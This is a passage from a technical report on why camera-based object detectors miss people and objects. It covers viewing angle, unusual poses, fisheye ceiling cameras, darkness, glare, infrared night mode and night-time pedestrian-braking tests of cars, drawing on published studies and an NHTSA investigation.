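| 1 m | 72° | 32% | 95% | 28 cm |
| 3 m | 45° | 71% | 71% | 21 cm |
| 5 m | 31° | 86% | 51% | 15 cm |
| 10 m | 17° | 96% | 29% | 9 cm |
| 20 m | 9° | 99% | 15% | 4 cm |

The rule is only approximate for a person close to the camera, because their head is much nearer to it than their feet are and so looks too large.

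From 10 m away, a 30 cm patch on the floor, such as a small puddle, is about 10 pixels wide but only 3 pixels high in the 640-pixel image of the earlier example camera. With cells 8 pixels apart, its box contains no cell centre in almost two thirds of positions. The same patch would be big enough to be found if it were upright.

Standing people and flat objects need opposite camera positions. To keep at least half of a person's height and half of a flat object's depth in view, α has to be between 30 and 60 degrees. This puts them at a distance along the floor of 0.58 to 1.73 times the camera's height, or 1.7 to 5.2 m for a camera at 3 m. Raising the camera to 6 m changes the range to 3.5 to 10.4 m, and the patch 10 m away keeps 15 cm of depth instead of 9 cm. The longer line of sight leaves about a tenth fewer pixels across the patch, but the gain in depth makes the extra height well worth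 having for floor objects.

### Why a network learns views

Foreshortening removes pixels, but a detector can also miss a large, sharp object because the view is unfamiliar. The training pictures are flat and carry no information about an object's solid shape, so the network learns only which patterns of edges and colours go with a label such as "chair". A chair viewed from a slightly different side produces similar patterns and usually gets the right label. From above, the same chair is a seat-shaped patch with no visible legs. If the training pictures included few such views, the network has not learned to link that pattern to the label.

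Convolutional networks, the most common kind in detectors, apply the same filters across the whole image. This helps them recognise an object on the left of the frame after learning it on the right. They have no comparable built-in way to recognise an object after it has turned.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, measured how narrow the range of learned views can be. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, on a plain background. They mainly tested Inception-v3, an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture and draws no boxes. It labelled 83% of ordinary views correctly. When they gave each object random rotations, positions and distances, the median share of correct labels fell to 3.09%.

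That number is far worse than a site should expect, because the random poses included upside-down buses and objects so far away that they were tiny. But from a pose that the classifier had labelled correctly, the smallest turn that produced a wrong label was typically only 8 to 10 degrees. The classifier did far better on ball-like objects, which look much the same from any angle.

The researchers also ran a detector, YOLOv3, on 13 of the objects, and it failed on 75.5% of the poses. But they had chosen poses that Inception-v3 had already misclassified with high confidence, so that figure isn't a general miss rate for unusual angles.

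Alcorn and colleagues took random poses of 30 objects that had caused errors and added them to the training set of an older classifier, AlexNet. Its error rate on new poses of the same objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it was still 89.2%. If AlexNet had learned the three-dimensional shape of a fire truck, it should have been better at recognizing a second fire truck. It seems to have learned many more views of the particular trucks in its training set.

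### Tests with real photographs

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) examined the question with photographs taken in people's homes instead of rendered images. Paid online workers photographed household objects in four kinds of room, from above, from the side and at 45 degrees, with the object in one of 50 rotations. An outline on the phone screen showed them how to hold or place it. The resulting dataset contains 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object. Six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of internet photographs, were tested on it, and their performance dropped by 40–45%.

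Angle accounts for only part of this, because many of the objects were also in rooms where they aren't usually found. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) also notes that performance improved by 20–30% when the models received just the object instead of the whole scene. Other things in the photograph therefore caused some of the original errors. A detector boxes each object separately, which should reduce that problem, but the two COCO-trained detectors described earlier still missed about half the ObjectNet objects.

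The OOD-CV benchmark does more to separate the causes. The first version, *OOD-CV* (2021), covered ten classes of rigid object, including cars, chairs and boats. For the extended version, *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), Zhao, Wang and colleagues collected more internet photographs that differed from the training images in one property but were otherwise similar. They removed training images that looked too much like the test images, so an "unseen pose" was new to the detector. The scores below are AP averaged over the classes.

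| What is unfamiliar in the test images | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6 | 43.9 |
| Object's shape | 34.9 | 39.2 |
| Object's texture | 34.6 | 37.4 |
| Object's pose | 30.4 | 33.4 |
| Weather | 28.3 | 31.3 |
| Background | 27.0 | 27.8 |

An unfamiliar pose lowers each detector's score by about a quarter, and combinations of unfamiliar properties lower it much more. Faster R-CNN keeps 75% of its score with an unfamiliar pose and 67% with an unfamiliar background. If the two effects multiplied, its score with both would be about 20, but Zhao and colleagues measured 7.6. The images with two unfamiliar properties may have been harder in other ways too. Still, the result is a reason for caution when installing a ceiling camera in a warehouse, where both the angle and the background are likely to be new to an off-the-shelf detector.

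Replacing the convolutional backbone with a transformer, a newer type of network, made no clear difference to how much was lost.

When a camera views an object from an unusual angle, the detector often still draws a box around it but gives it the wrong label. This accounted for more than half of the misses in the robot-camera test by Miller and colleagues. A site that needs to know whether a walkway is clear can therefore raise an alarm for a box of any class. It would then catch a toolbox labelled "suitcase", but it would also raise more false alarms for things that are allowed to be there.

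### What newer models have changed

Recognition has improved a great deal with larger networks and more training data. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that very large networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images were fairly robust to unusual poses. One of the best, a version of EfficientNet trained on 300 million images, failed on 14.5% of random poses. This result isn't directly comparable with Inception-v3's because Alcorn's test was harder in several respects, but the improvement is too large for the difference in tests to explain all of it.

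In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave humans and models the same test. They rendered 51 kinds of object upright and rotated, without a background, and offered two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. With unlimited time, people identified 98.9% of the rotated objects correctly. The best of five networks built only for vision scored 70.1%. GPT-4 and Claude models were also much less accurate on rotated objects than on upright ones, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on the rotated objects.

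The researchers had picked some of the poses because they fooled EfficientNet, which biases the test against networks. On the rotated poses that EfficientNet had recognised, people were nearly perfect and the best vision-only network reached 82%. These are 2024 models, and choosing between two labels is much easier than finding an object in a cluttered frame. The human and Gemini scores show that the pictures contained enough information to recognise the objects, but people needed time to use it. When the picture disappeared after 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell towards that of the networks.

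Recent detectors still miss objects at oblique angles. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) tested a system based on YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for objects the user describes in words. The system detected more than 90% of construction-site objects at viewing angles up to 30 degrees, and 77.1% at 75 degrees. Traffic cones and barrels, which look the same from every side, were among the easiest to detect. Signs and barricades did worse at oblique angles, which is consistent with foreshortening, since a flat sign turned by 75 degrees appears only 26% as wide. Cones and barrels were also common in the detector's training data, so their symmetry may not be the only reason they were easier to detect.

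*AstroPIE-53* (2026) found a much larger drop when it ran three current detectors on images of astronauts. From the front, Grounding DINO (another open-vocabulary detector) had an AP of about 95 at the 0.5 pass mark, and RF-DETR and YOLO26 had about 86. From behind, none of them exceeded 25, and YOLO26 scored about 2. The angle probably explains only some of this. All three also did much worse on people in spacesuits and on people far from the camera, and a backpack hides most of a suited astronaut seen from behind. A nurse walking away from a ward camera is unlikely to cause as large a drop, but it would still be unwise to test a detector only with people who face the camera.

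The networks that many newer vision systems build on also have trouble with unfamiliar viewing angles. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) gave such networks a few reference views of an object and measured how well they could pick it out from new viewpoints. Performance fell as the new viewpoint got further from the reference views. DINOv3 and CLIP held up better than most, but every model had trouble with a thin guitar stand.

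### People who kneel, lie down or use a wheelchair

A person can change shape more than almost any other object that detectors are used to find on a site. Suppose someone 1.7 m tall, 50 cm wide and 25 cm thick is 10 m from the example camera, which is 3 m up. Standing, they are about 54 pixels high and 16 wide in the shrunken image. Lying across the view, they are about 12 high and 54 wide. Lying with their feet towards the camera, they are about 23 high and 16 wide, and much of that is shoes and legs. At the same distance, this last box has less than half the area of the first and shows hardly any of the outline of a standing person.

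In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) measured how well a detector finds construction workers who kneel, squat or bend over. They rendered 200 scenes with the same people in the same places, first standing and then in poses taken from real footage. They used a small YOLO11 model fine-tuned on 200 photographs from a public construction dataset. It detected 54.6% of the 968 people when they stood, and its detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower for the other poses.

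Crouching also makes a person shorter in the image, so the researchers checked whether size alone explained the loss. They selected 130 people who were clear of each other and of the frame's edges. Shrinking the standing figures to the height of the posed ones narrowed the gap in recall from 29 points to 18, while enlarging the posed figures instead left a gap of 25. An open-vocabulary detector, OWLv2, also found fewer people in the real-life poses across all the scenes, but for the 130 selected people the difference could have been due to chance.

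The tests used rendered people and a lightly trained detector, and swapping one set of human models for another changed recall by 17 points, as much as the poses did. The absolute figures therefore mean little for a real site. The size-matched comparison is more useful because it suggests that a longer lens alone will not make kneeling workers as easy to detect as standing ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also found one reason such poses are scarce in training data. Labelling body joints by hand is expensive, so their pipeline estimated the joints automatically and discarded uncertain estimates. Low poses are hard to estimate, and the filter kept them at between 26% and 66% of the rate for other poses, depending on which of four checks was used to identify them. These checks can mislabel a pose, and they cover only people the detector had already found. If a filter keeps kneeling people at half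 the rate of standing ones, a kneeling pose that makes up 4% of the footage ends up as about 2% of the training set. The discarded boxes were often usable, so the researchers recommend keeping every valid box for training the detector, even when the joint estimates are uncertain.

Wheelchair users can be difficult to detect for similar reasons. They sit lower than a standing adult, the chair hides part of their legs, and from the side their outline is nearly as wide as it is tall. COCO has classes for "person", "chair" and "bicycle" but none for wheelchairs. A detector might still find the person's head and shoulders easily, but good results on standing staff don't show that it will. A hospital or shop needs to measure detection of wheelchair users separately in its tests, and do the same for people lying on the floor, whom fall alarms are meant to detect.

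### Ceiling and fisheye cameras

A camera looking straight down from the ceiling covers a room with few blind spots, because people rarely block one another from that angle. But it records mostly heads and shoulders, a view that is rare in everyday photographs. A person's outline looks roughly round from above, and the face, legs and clothing that distinguish a person in ordinary pictures are hidden or squashed.

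Many ceiling cameras have a fisheye lens, which fits a half-sphere into a circular image. In a common design, an object's distance from the centre of the image is proportional to its angle from straight down. If the circle is 640 pixels across, each degree takes up 3.6 pixels. If the camera is 3 m above the floor and a person stands 5 m away along the floor, their feet are at 59 degrees and their head is at 75, so they appear about 58 pixels long and 24 wide.

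When a camera looks straight down from the ceiling, a standing person's head points away from the centre of the image. Someone walking in a circle around the camera appears upright at the top of the image, sideways at the left and right, and upside down at the bottom. Ordinary photographs mostly show people upright, so a detector trained on them may miss the same person halfway round the circle.

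Ordinary boxes also fit tilted objects badly, because their sides are parallel to the edges of the image. For the 58 by 24 pixel person tilted at 45 degrees, the box is a 58-pixel square, of which the person's own rectangle fills only 41%. If a second person stands shoulder to shoulder with them, the two boxes have an IoU of about 1/3, although neither person hides the other. If they stand a little closer together, non-maximum suppression may delete one of the boxes.

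One way to deal with this is to cut the fisheye image into sectors, turn each one upright and flatten it into an ordinary-looking view. A normal detector is then more likely to detect people near the edge, but it has to run once per sector, people on a seam may appear twice, and those directly below the camera still look like heads and shoulders. Another way is to use a detector built for overhead images, which rotates each box to line up with the person. This avoids the loose boxes and needs only one pass. However, the detector has to be trained on overhead pictures labelled with tilted boxes, and it may not work if the site later swaps the fisheye for a normal wall camera.

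### Training on more views

The easiest remedy is to rotate the existing training pictures. This works well for fisheye cameras, and it can help with detecting people lying down, because a picture of a standing person turned by 90 degrees looks rather like someone lying on their back, seen from above. But rotation can't show a side of the object that the camera didn't capture, such as the top of a forklift photographed from the front.

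Changing colours and textures helps even less with angles. Zhao and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on pictures altered with a method called PixMix. The score rose by 6.4 points for unfamiliar weather but by only 2.0 for unfamiliar poses, barely more than the 1.4 it gained on familiar images. (Their text says that such methods slightly reduce performance on unfamiliar poses, but their detection results show these small gains.)

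Rendered 3D models can supply views from every missing side, with exact boxes and without manual labelling. But as the AlexNet result shows, a site that renders one pallet truck from a thousand angles may get a detector that recognises only that truck, so the variety of models matters as much as the variety of angles. Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tested whether training on their rendered workers improves detection in real footage.

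Pictures from the installed camera are the surest way to match both the viewing angle and the background. Staff may have to act out rare poses, such as lying on the floor, because months of ordinary footage can contain very few examples. Someone then has to label the images, and new ones have to be collected and labelled if the camera moves.

### Adding a second viewpoint

With a second camera at right angles to the first, at least one of them always records about 71% or more of the width of an upright flat object. If the object is turned by an angle φ from the first camera, the first records cos φ of its width and the second records sin φ. A second camera at the same height and distance doesn't help with a puddle, because both cameras lose the same share of its depth. Only a higher or closer camera improves the view.

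Software usually combines two cameras by raising an alarm if either one detects the object. If each camera misses 20% of people and the misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. But the misses are often related. A kneeling worker, for example, is in an unusual pose from either angle. In the worst case, both cameras miss the same 20%.

*ERPPO* (2026) proposes moving a single camera to get a better view when a detection is ambiguous. Robots can do this, but motorised ceiling cameras can only turn and zoom, so they can put more pixels on an object without showing another side of it.

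Earlier frames can sometimes replace a second camera. In *Efficient Detection and Tracking of Human Using 3D LiDAR Sensor*, Gómez, Aycard and Baber (2023) used a laser scanner instead of a camera, with a shape rule that recognises people only when they stand or walk. Once their software has classified the same object as a person in three consecutive scans, it starts a track and follows that person even when they crouch or jump. The same method works with camera detectors, but it needs a good first view, so someone already on the floor when the camera restarts has no track to continue. The shape rule also excludes anything about as wide as it is tall, which could rule out a wheelchair user seen from the side.

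### Fixing the camera's position

Mounting rules take little effort and make a detector's test results easier to reuse. Site staff can set the camera's height, tilt and maximum distance for each task, using the 30-to-60-degree range where the detector must find both upright people and flat objects. They can also keep a reference picture from the day of the test. If a ladder knocks the bracket, they can compare the current view with that picture to see the change, then straighten the camera or repeat the test.

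Ceiling height, racking and sprinkler pipes often rule out the best camera position. A camera on a mobile cart or truck has no fixed angle to the scene, so its detector needs testing over the full range of views expected in use. Even with a perfectly mounted camera, people's posture and orientation vary, so the test has to include workers who kneel, bend and turn their backs.

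## How do darkness, glare and reflections cause failures?

A detector finds an object by differences in brightness and colour between it and its surroundings. Poor light shrinks those differences or hides them in noise, even when the object is close and faces the camera. This problem starts in the camera's sensor, before any software processes the image.

### Too few photons

Each pixel of a sensor collects particles of light (photons) during the exposure. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N of them on average, the count varies by about √N from frame to frame. This variation is called photon noise, and the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N, or √N. A hundredfold loss of light, from 10,000 photons to 100, therefore cuts the ratio from 100 to 10. In very dark scenes, noise from the sensor's electronics makes the ratio fall even faster.

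Suppose that in good light each pixel collects 10,000 photons from a floor and 8,000 from a dark jacket. The difference of 2,000 is 15 times its noise, which is √(10,000 + 8,000), or 134. With a hundredth of the light, the difference is 20 and the noise is 13. The ratio falls to 1.5, so about one jacket pixel in 15 comes out brighter than the floor pixel beside it.

Large objects are easier to detect through this noise, because averaging n pixels cuts it by a factor of √n. In the earlier example of a full HD camera with a 90-degree lens and a frame shrunk to 640 pixels wide, a standing person at 10 m covers about 860 pixels and a 20 cm tool covers about 36. Averaging over the whole object would cut the noise 29-fold for the person but only 6-fold for the tool. A network can't average this neatly, because it has no advance information about which pixels belong together, but small objects still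 tend to be missed first as the light fades.

A camera can brighten a dark picture by raising the gain, which amplifies the sensor's signal and its noise equally. Many cameras then smooth away the noise, which also removes small details.

The alternative is a longer exposure, which collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. A person walking across the view at 1.5 m/s moves 10 cm in 1/15 of a second. At 10 m from the example camera, that is about 10 pixels in the original frame and 3 in the shrunken one. The blur affects mainly the edges of the person's body, but smears a 20 cm tool in their hand over half its width. That proportion is the same at every distance, so a longer lens doesn't help. An exposure of 1/15 of a second also limits the video to 15 frames per second.

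### Bright windows, glare and flicker

A sensor can also fail because part of the scene is too bright. Its dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest things it can record in one exposure. Suppose each pixel saturates at 10,000 photons, and the sky outside a window is 2,000 times brighter than the jacket of someone standing in front of the window. If the camera exposes the sky to just below saturation, each jacket pixel collects only 5 photons. If it exposes for the jacket instead, the window turns solid white and light scattered in the lens spills over the person's outline.

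Automatic exposure usually follows the brightness of the whole frame or its centre, so a person against a window often becomes a black silhouette. The adjustment also takes time, so several frames may be almost entirely white when a loading door opens on a sunny day or a truck drives out of a dark warehouse.

Glare reduces contrast in a similar way. When a lamp or low sun shines into the lens, some of the light scatters and adds the same brightness to every part of the image. A floor with a brightness of 100 and a jacket with a brightness of 50 differ by a factor of two. If scattered light adds 400 to both, they become 500 and 450, a difference of only 11%. Dust and grease on the lens make this worse. Lamps reflected in a polished or wet floor can also saturate patches of the image, hiding anything there.

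Reflections in glass can hide a whole scene. A window pane reflects about 8% of the light that hits it squarely. If a camera points out through it from a room 100 times brighter than the yard outside, the reflection of the room is almost nine times as bright as the yard. At dusk, the camera may therefore record mainly the room behind it. Reflections can also cause false alarms if a detector labels a mirror image as a person.

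Shadows create edges in an image that are not the edges of objects. A shadow across a worker can make one part of the worker bright and another dark, and the boundary between them moves as the sun or a vehicle moves.

Many lamps flicker at twice the mains frequency, which is 100 times a second in Europe and 120 in North America. With a very short exposure, a camera captures the lamp at a different point of its cycle in each frame. At 30 frames per second and 100 flickers per second, the brightness pattern repeats every three frames, and detections with scores near the confidence threshold may appear and disappear at the same rate. Sensors that read out one row after another also record dark bands across the picture. Setting the exposure to a whole number of flicker periods, such as 1/100 or 1/50 of a second in Europe, removes both effects but may overexpose the image in bright daylight.

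### What night mode changes

Many security cameras switch to near-infrared at night. They move aside the filter that normally blocks infrared light and turn on small lamps whose light people can barely see. This lets a camera monitor a ward or storeroom without waking patients or lighting the building.

In infrared mode, the picture has no useful colour, so an orange vest, a red fire extinguisher and a coloured spill all appear in shades of grey. Many dyes that look black to people reflect infrared well, so a dark uniform may appear pale. A detector trained on daytime colour photographs has been trained on few such pictures.

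The lamps also light the scene unevenly. Their beams spread out with distance, so a person 3 m away receives 25 times as much light as one 15 m away. If the camera exposes for the nearer person, the far end of the corridor stays dark. Cobwebs, dust and insects close to the lens show up as bright blobs. Anyone who uses the camera around the clock therefore has to test the detector in both modes, and around dusk, when the camera switches between them.

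### How much detectors miss at night

In *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras*, Tung, Kelleher and colleagues (2018) collected more than 5 million images from 140 public cameras over 24 hours. They ran YOLO on the images and checked a small subset by hand. To compare day and night, they chose cameras likely to capture many people and vehicles and labelled one image per hour from each.

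| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Cars found | 80% | 12% |
| People found | 60% | 6% |
| Cars reported where there were none | 1% | 29% |

YOLO's confidence score for one parked pickup truck fell from 0.80 at 8 pm to 0.64 at 9 pm. At 10 pm, when only streetlights lit the truck, YOLO missed it. The 9 pm box had an IoU of 0.36, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so a test would have counted the truck as missed even though the detection might still have set off an alarm. Most of YOLO's false car detections were streetlights that looked like headlights.

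Tung and colleagues also compared 180 images taken one second apart by three cameras. Over 12 seconds, one person was at a street café, but YOLO detected zero, one or two people. So nightfall does not cause some of the inconsistency. The detector is eight years old, and its exact miss rates are a poor guide to those of a current one. But the researchers had removed the grainiest images and kept those with clearly visible people and cars, which should have made the test easier.

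Darkness appears to cause much less trouble in ExDark, a set of low-light internet photographs. In the earlier comparison by Miller and colleagues, Faster R-CNN missed about the same share of objects in ExDark as in COCO. The two sets contain different objects, so this doesn't show that darkness is harmless. People who take photographs at night also hold the camera still and discard the failures, so good results on such pictures are weak evidence that a detector will work in a car park at 3 am.

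In a small experiment reported by Ma, Zhong and Shi (2025) in *ICanC*, a camera-based detector found every pedestrian by day, 25% at night, and all of them at night with a flashlight. A laser scanner (lidar), which supplies its own light, found 87.5% at night. These percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so the test may have involved as few as eight pedestrians. Still, the flashlight result suggests that the detector missed people in the dark only because it lacked a usable picture.

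### Image noise and newer detectors

Open-vocabulary detectors learn from far more varied images than the 2018 version of YOLO did, which might make them less sensitive to poor image quality. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested six families of these detectors on artificially degraded images, mainly using pixelation, motion blur and the shimmer of hot air. The main tests did not cover darkness, but long exposures at night often cause blur, and the researchers report similar trends for simulated high-gain noise and fog.

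On pixelated COCO images, a large version of YOLO-World kept only 22% of its normal score, falling from 45.4 to 10.1. A small version of MM-Grounding-DINO kept 58%, falling from 50.4 to 29.2, and the largest GLEE model kept 84%. The type and depth of the backbone accounted for much of the difference between detectors. Transformers generally did better than convolutional networks, and larger models did better than smaller ones, while the amount of training data had little effect. This is a problem for sites that want a small, fast detector to run beside the camera.

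Rewording the prompt barely helped either. When the researchers added descriptions of low image quality to the captions, the models kept about the same share of their scores as they did without them. Prompting a detector with "a person in a dark corridor" instead of "a person" is therefore unlikely to help much when the image is poor.

Objects that count as large in COCO withstood pixelation better than small ones. Detectors coped well when an image contained only one object, but they lost more of their score once there were more than three, and the loss levelled off at around ten. The researchers were surprised that overlap between objects made almost no difference to the extra loss caused by pixelation. A half-hidden person can still be hard to detect in a clean image.

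Detectors can look more robust when a test set has fewer very small objects and less crowded images. On ODinW-13, a collection of 13 smaller datasets, detectors kept about 60% of their score under strong pixelation, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. Only about 10% of ODinW-13's objects are very small, compared with 42% in COCO, and about half its images contain a single object, compared with 12% in COCO. Pathak and colleagues conclude that ODinW-13 can give a false impression of robustness. A supplier's demonstration with one person in the middle of an empty room has the same weakness. A fairer night test includes distant people and several people at once.

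### Night tests of cars

Road vehicles provide the best-documented field evidence, because independent organisations test them and authorities investigate their crashes. Many new cars have pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it detects someone in the road. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) cites earlier work in which these systems cut police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but brought no benefit on unlit roads at night.

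Kidd and Spivey of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing the road in the dark. They varied the mannequin's clothing and the street lighting. The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda in 88%.

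For the Mazda, the effect of clothing varied with the lighting. The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact with low-beam headlights, where 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Mannequin's clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with a reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips at the joints | 0% | 0% | 0% |

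The average with white clothing was 34%, and extra street lighting made little difference to it. The Honda didn't slow down for the reflective jacket or the strips at any lighting level. The Subaru stopped in every trial but one.

The result with the strips is the most worrying for workplaces. Strips on the wrists, ankles and other joints help human drivers recognise a moving person, yet two of the three cars stopped responding when the mannequin wore them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate bright segments instead of a human shape, but they could not confirm this. They also did not test the fluorescent clothing with reflective bands that road workers usually wear.

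AAA, the American motoring association, tested high-visibility clothing in 2025. Carrier Management (2025) reports that cars in AAA's night tests avoided an ordinarily dressed mannequin in 60% of runs, compared with none in 2019. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, an article on the same tests, high-visibility clothing had effects ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. A buyer therefore can't assume either result for an untested system.

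A security camera in night mode may have the same problem. Reflective strips send light back towards its source, and the camera's infrared lamps sit right beside its lens, so the strips appear very bright while the rest of the worker stays dim. None of these car tests measured this effect, but a warehouse can check for it by having someone in a standard vest walk through the camera's view after dark.

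The IIHS tests measured braking, which also depends on how the car's software uses a detection, and they included at most three trials per condition. They also didn't test cameras alone, because two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras. The paper doesn't specify which two, but at least one of the two cars that failed to respond to the strips must have had radar. A second sensor therefore doesn't guarantee that the software will brake when the camera fails to recognise a person.

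### When the camera does not know it is blinded

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, so darkness and glare don't affect it, and fog and dust affect it much less than they affect a camera. Tesla began removing radar from its perception system in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone for its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating that system in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility.

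By March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. The investigation focuses on the software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to recognise glare or airborne obstructions such as dust, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one Tesla's driving system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

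NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation. In July 2026 it asked Tesla for more information, including an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency gave Tesla extra time for some of the answers. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) said the analysis covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles but did not report an outcome.

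The investigation has not established that radar would have prevented these crashes, and nine crashes without a comparison group can't show that camera-only cars are more dangerous. Some older cases are also poor evidence. Ma and colleagues say that a Tesla that hit a truck before sunrise in 2019 relied only on cameras, but by NHTSA's dates a car of that age probably still used radar.

When a fixed camera can't see a corridor, the detector outputs no boxes, just as it would if the corridor were empty, so staff get no warning. Simple software can measure each frame's average brightness, share of saturated pixels and sharpness, and alert staff when these leave the range in which the site tested the detector. This check catches a failed lamp or strong light shining into the lens, but it can easily miss a small patch of glare that hides one person in an otherwise normal picture.

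### Adding light

Adding light addresses the cause directly, and it has the best experimental support of the remedies here. With the mannequin in black and no street lighting, switching from low to high beams raised the Honda's average speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%. Street lighting helped less consistently, though Kidd and Spivey found no sign that it made any car perform worse. Four times the light doubles the signal-to-noise ratio set by photon noise. A camera can instead use the extra light to cut the exposure time to a quarter, which reduces a 10-pixel motion blur to 2.5 pixels.

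The direction of the light matters too. Kidd and Spivey cite a US recommendation that pedestrian crossings be lit to 20 lux, measured 1.5 m above the road, with the lamps at least 3 m before the crossing so that pedestrians look brighter than their background. A camera on a wall records mostly the upright surfaces of people. The side of a worker facing the camera can be in shadow even when a light meter on the floor under a ceiling lamp gives a good reading.

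Some rooms have to stay dark, such as wards at night and operating theatres during some procedures, so cameras there usually rely on infrared lamps. Lamps placed away from the camera spread light more evenly than built-in ones, and less of their light bounces off dust and reflective strips into the lens.

Another option is to switch on lights only when needed. In the system that Ma and colleagues built for vehicles, a lidar tracks nearby objects and turns on the headlights if one is approaching and could arrive within a set time. With a setting of 3 seconds, someone walking towards a stationary vehicle at 1.5 m/s would trigger the lights from 4.5 m away. Because the rule depends on movement, a person lying still on the floor would never trigger the lights if a site used it with a fixed sensor. Ordinary motion-activated lighting has the same limitation.

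Moving the camera or the lamp is often the cheapest way to reduce glare. A camera mounted on the same wall as the windows, facing into the room, doesn't have them as a bright background. A polarising filter can remove much of the reflection from a shiny floor, but it also blocks at least half of the light, so it is a poor choice for a camera that must work at night.

### High-dynamic-range sensors

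High-dynamic-range cameras combine a short exposure, which preserves the bright parts of a scene, with a long one, which captures the dark parts. In the window example, a second exposure 16 times as long would collect 80 photons per pixel from the jacket instead of 5, raising the signal-to-noise ratio from about 2 to about 9.

If the camera takes the exposures one after the other, a moving person is in a slightly different place in each, and the combined picture may show a double edge. Some sensors avoid this by capturing the scene all at once with pixels of different sensitivity. The camera must also compress the wider range of brightness into an ordinary image, which can make people look flat or oddly bright. These cameras work well at entrances and loading doors, but they add little in a uniformly dark room, where every part of the scene needs the long exposure.

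### Night images and artificial brightening

Training on night images from the installed camera teaches a detector what people look like in grainy or infrared pictures. It can't help when noise has erased a person from the image, and it may make the detector worse on other kinds of images. Pathak and colleagues trained an open-vocabulary detector, GLIP, on street scenes in varied weather. Its overall score on such scenes rose from 31.4 to 66.4, but its score on COCO fell from 46.6 to 3.0. On a separate set of foggy images, its score fell from 32.6 to 31.6.

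A lighter method left the original network unchanged and trained only added parameters, about 1% as many as the network already had. It scored 55.2 on the street scenes and still scored 33.4 on COCO. A site that fine-tunes on night images should therefore include daytime images in the training set and repeat its daytime tests afterwards.

Brightening a dark image before detection doesn't improve its signal-to-noise ratio, even though the result looks much better to people. Multiplying every pixel by ten turns a signal of 100 with noise of 10 into a signal of 1,000 with noise of 100, so the ratio stays at 10. Brightening also can't restore shades lost to compression. If a dark corner of a stored image contains only six shades of grey, stretching them over the full range still leaves six.

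Brightening dark images can still help an off-the-shelf detector, because its filters were trained on well-exposed pictures and may respond weakly to very dark ones. The benefit should shrink once the detector has been trained on dark images. Ma and colleagues report, in a summary of earlier research, that detectors trained on artificially altered dark images did no better than those trained on the originals.

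More elaborate methods use a neural network to restore the image. *Survey and Performance Analysis of Deep Learning Based Object Detection* (Ahmed, Hashmi and colleagues, 2021) describes one that converts night scenes into daytime ones before running Faster R-CNN. Such a network fills in plausible detail that may not match the real scene. Another method in the survey connects a network trained on very dark images directly to YOLO's internal features, without producing a brightened picture. Its developers reported detections in scenes lit by less than 1 lux. Because a better-looking picture doesn't prove that the detector misses fewer objects, the deciding test for any of these methods is to run the detector on the same labelled night frames with and without the extra step, at the same rate of false alarms.

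### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so it needs no lamp. Visible glare and shadows hardly affect it, and a person in a cool warehouse stands out even in complete darkness. The contrast fades when the surroundings approach skin temperature, and a thick blanket can hide much of a patient's heat. Ordinary window glass blocks this radiation, so the camera can't see through a closed window, and polished metal can reflect a person's heat like a mirror.

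Low resolution also limits thermal cameras. With a 90-degree lens, a thermal camera with an image 160 pixels wide, like those in the Prague museum, would record a standing person 10 m away as about 14 pixels tall and 4 wide. Even after its image is shrunk, the example colour camera records a person that small only at 40 m.

A detector used with a thermal camera also needs thermal training images. Ahmed and colleagues describe a study in which a YOLO model trained from scratch on thermal images did better than one trained first on other images and then fine-tuned on thermal ones. The model trained from scratch still did worse on views from above, so a thermal camera on the ceiling would solve the lighting problem but reintroduce the problem of unfamiliar angles.

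## What happens when the object is partly or wholly hidden?

A camera can have enough pixels, good light and a familiar angle and still record only part of an object, or none of it. A stack of boxes may stand in front of a worker, or a blanket may cover a patient. Hidden objects fall into four groups:

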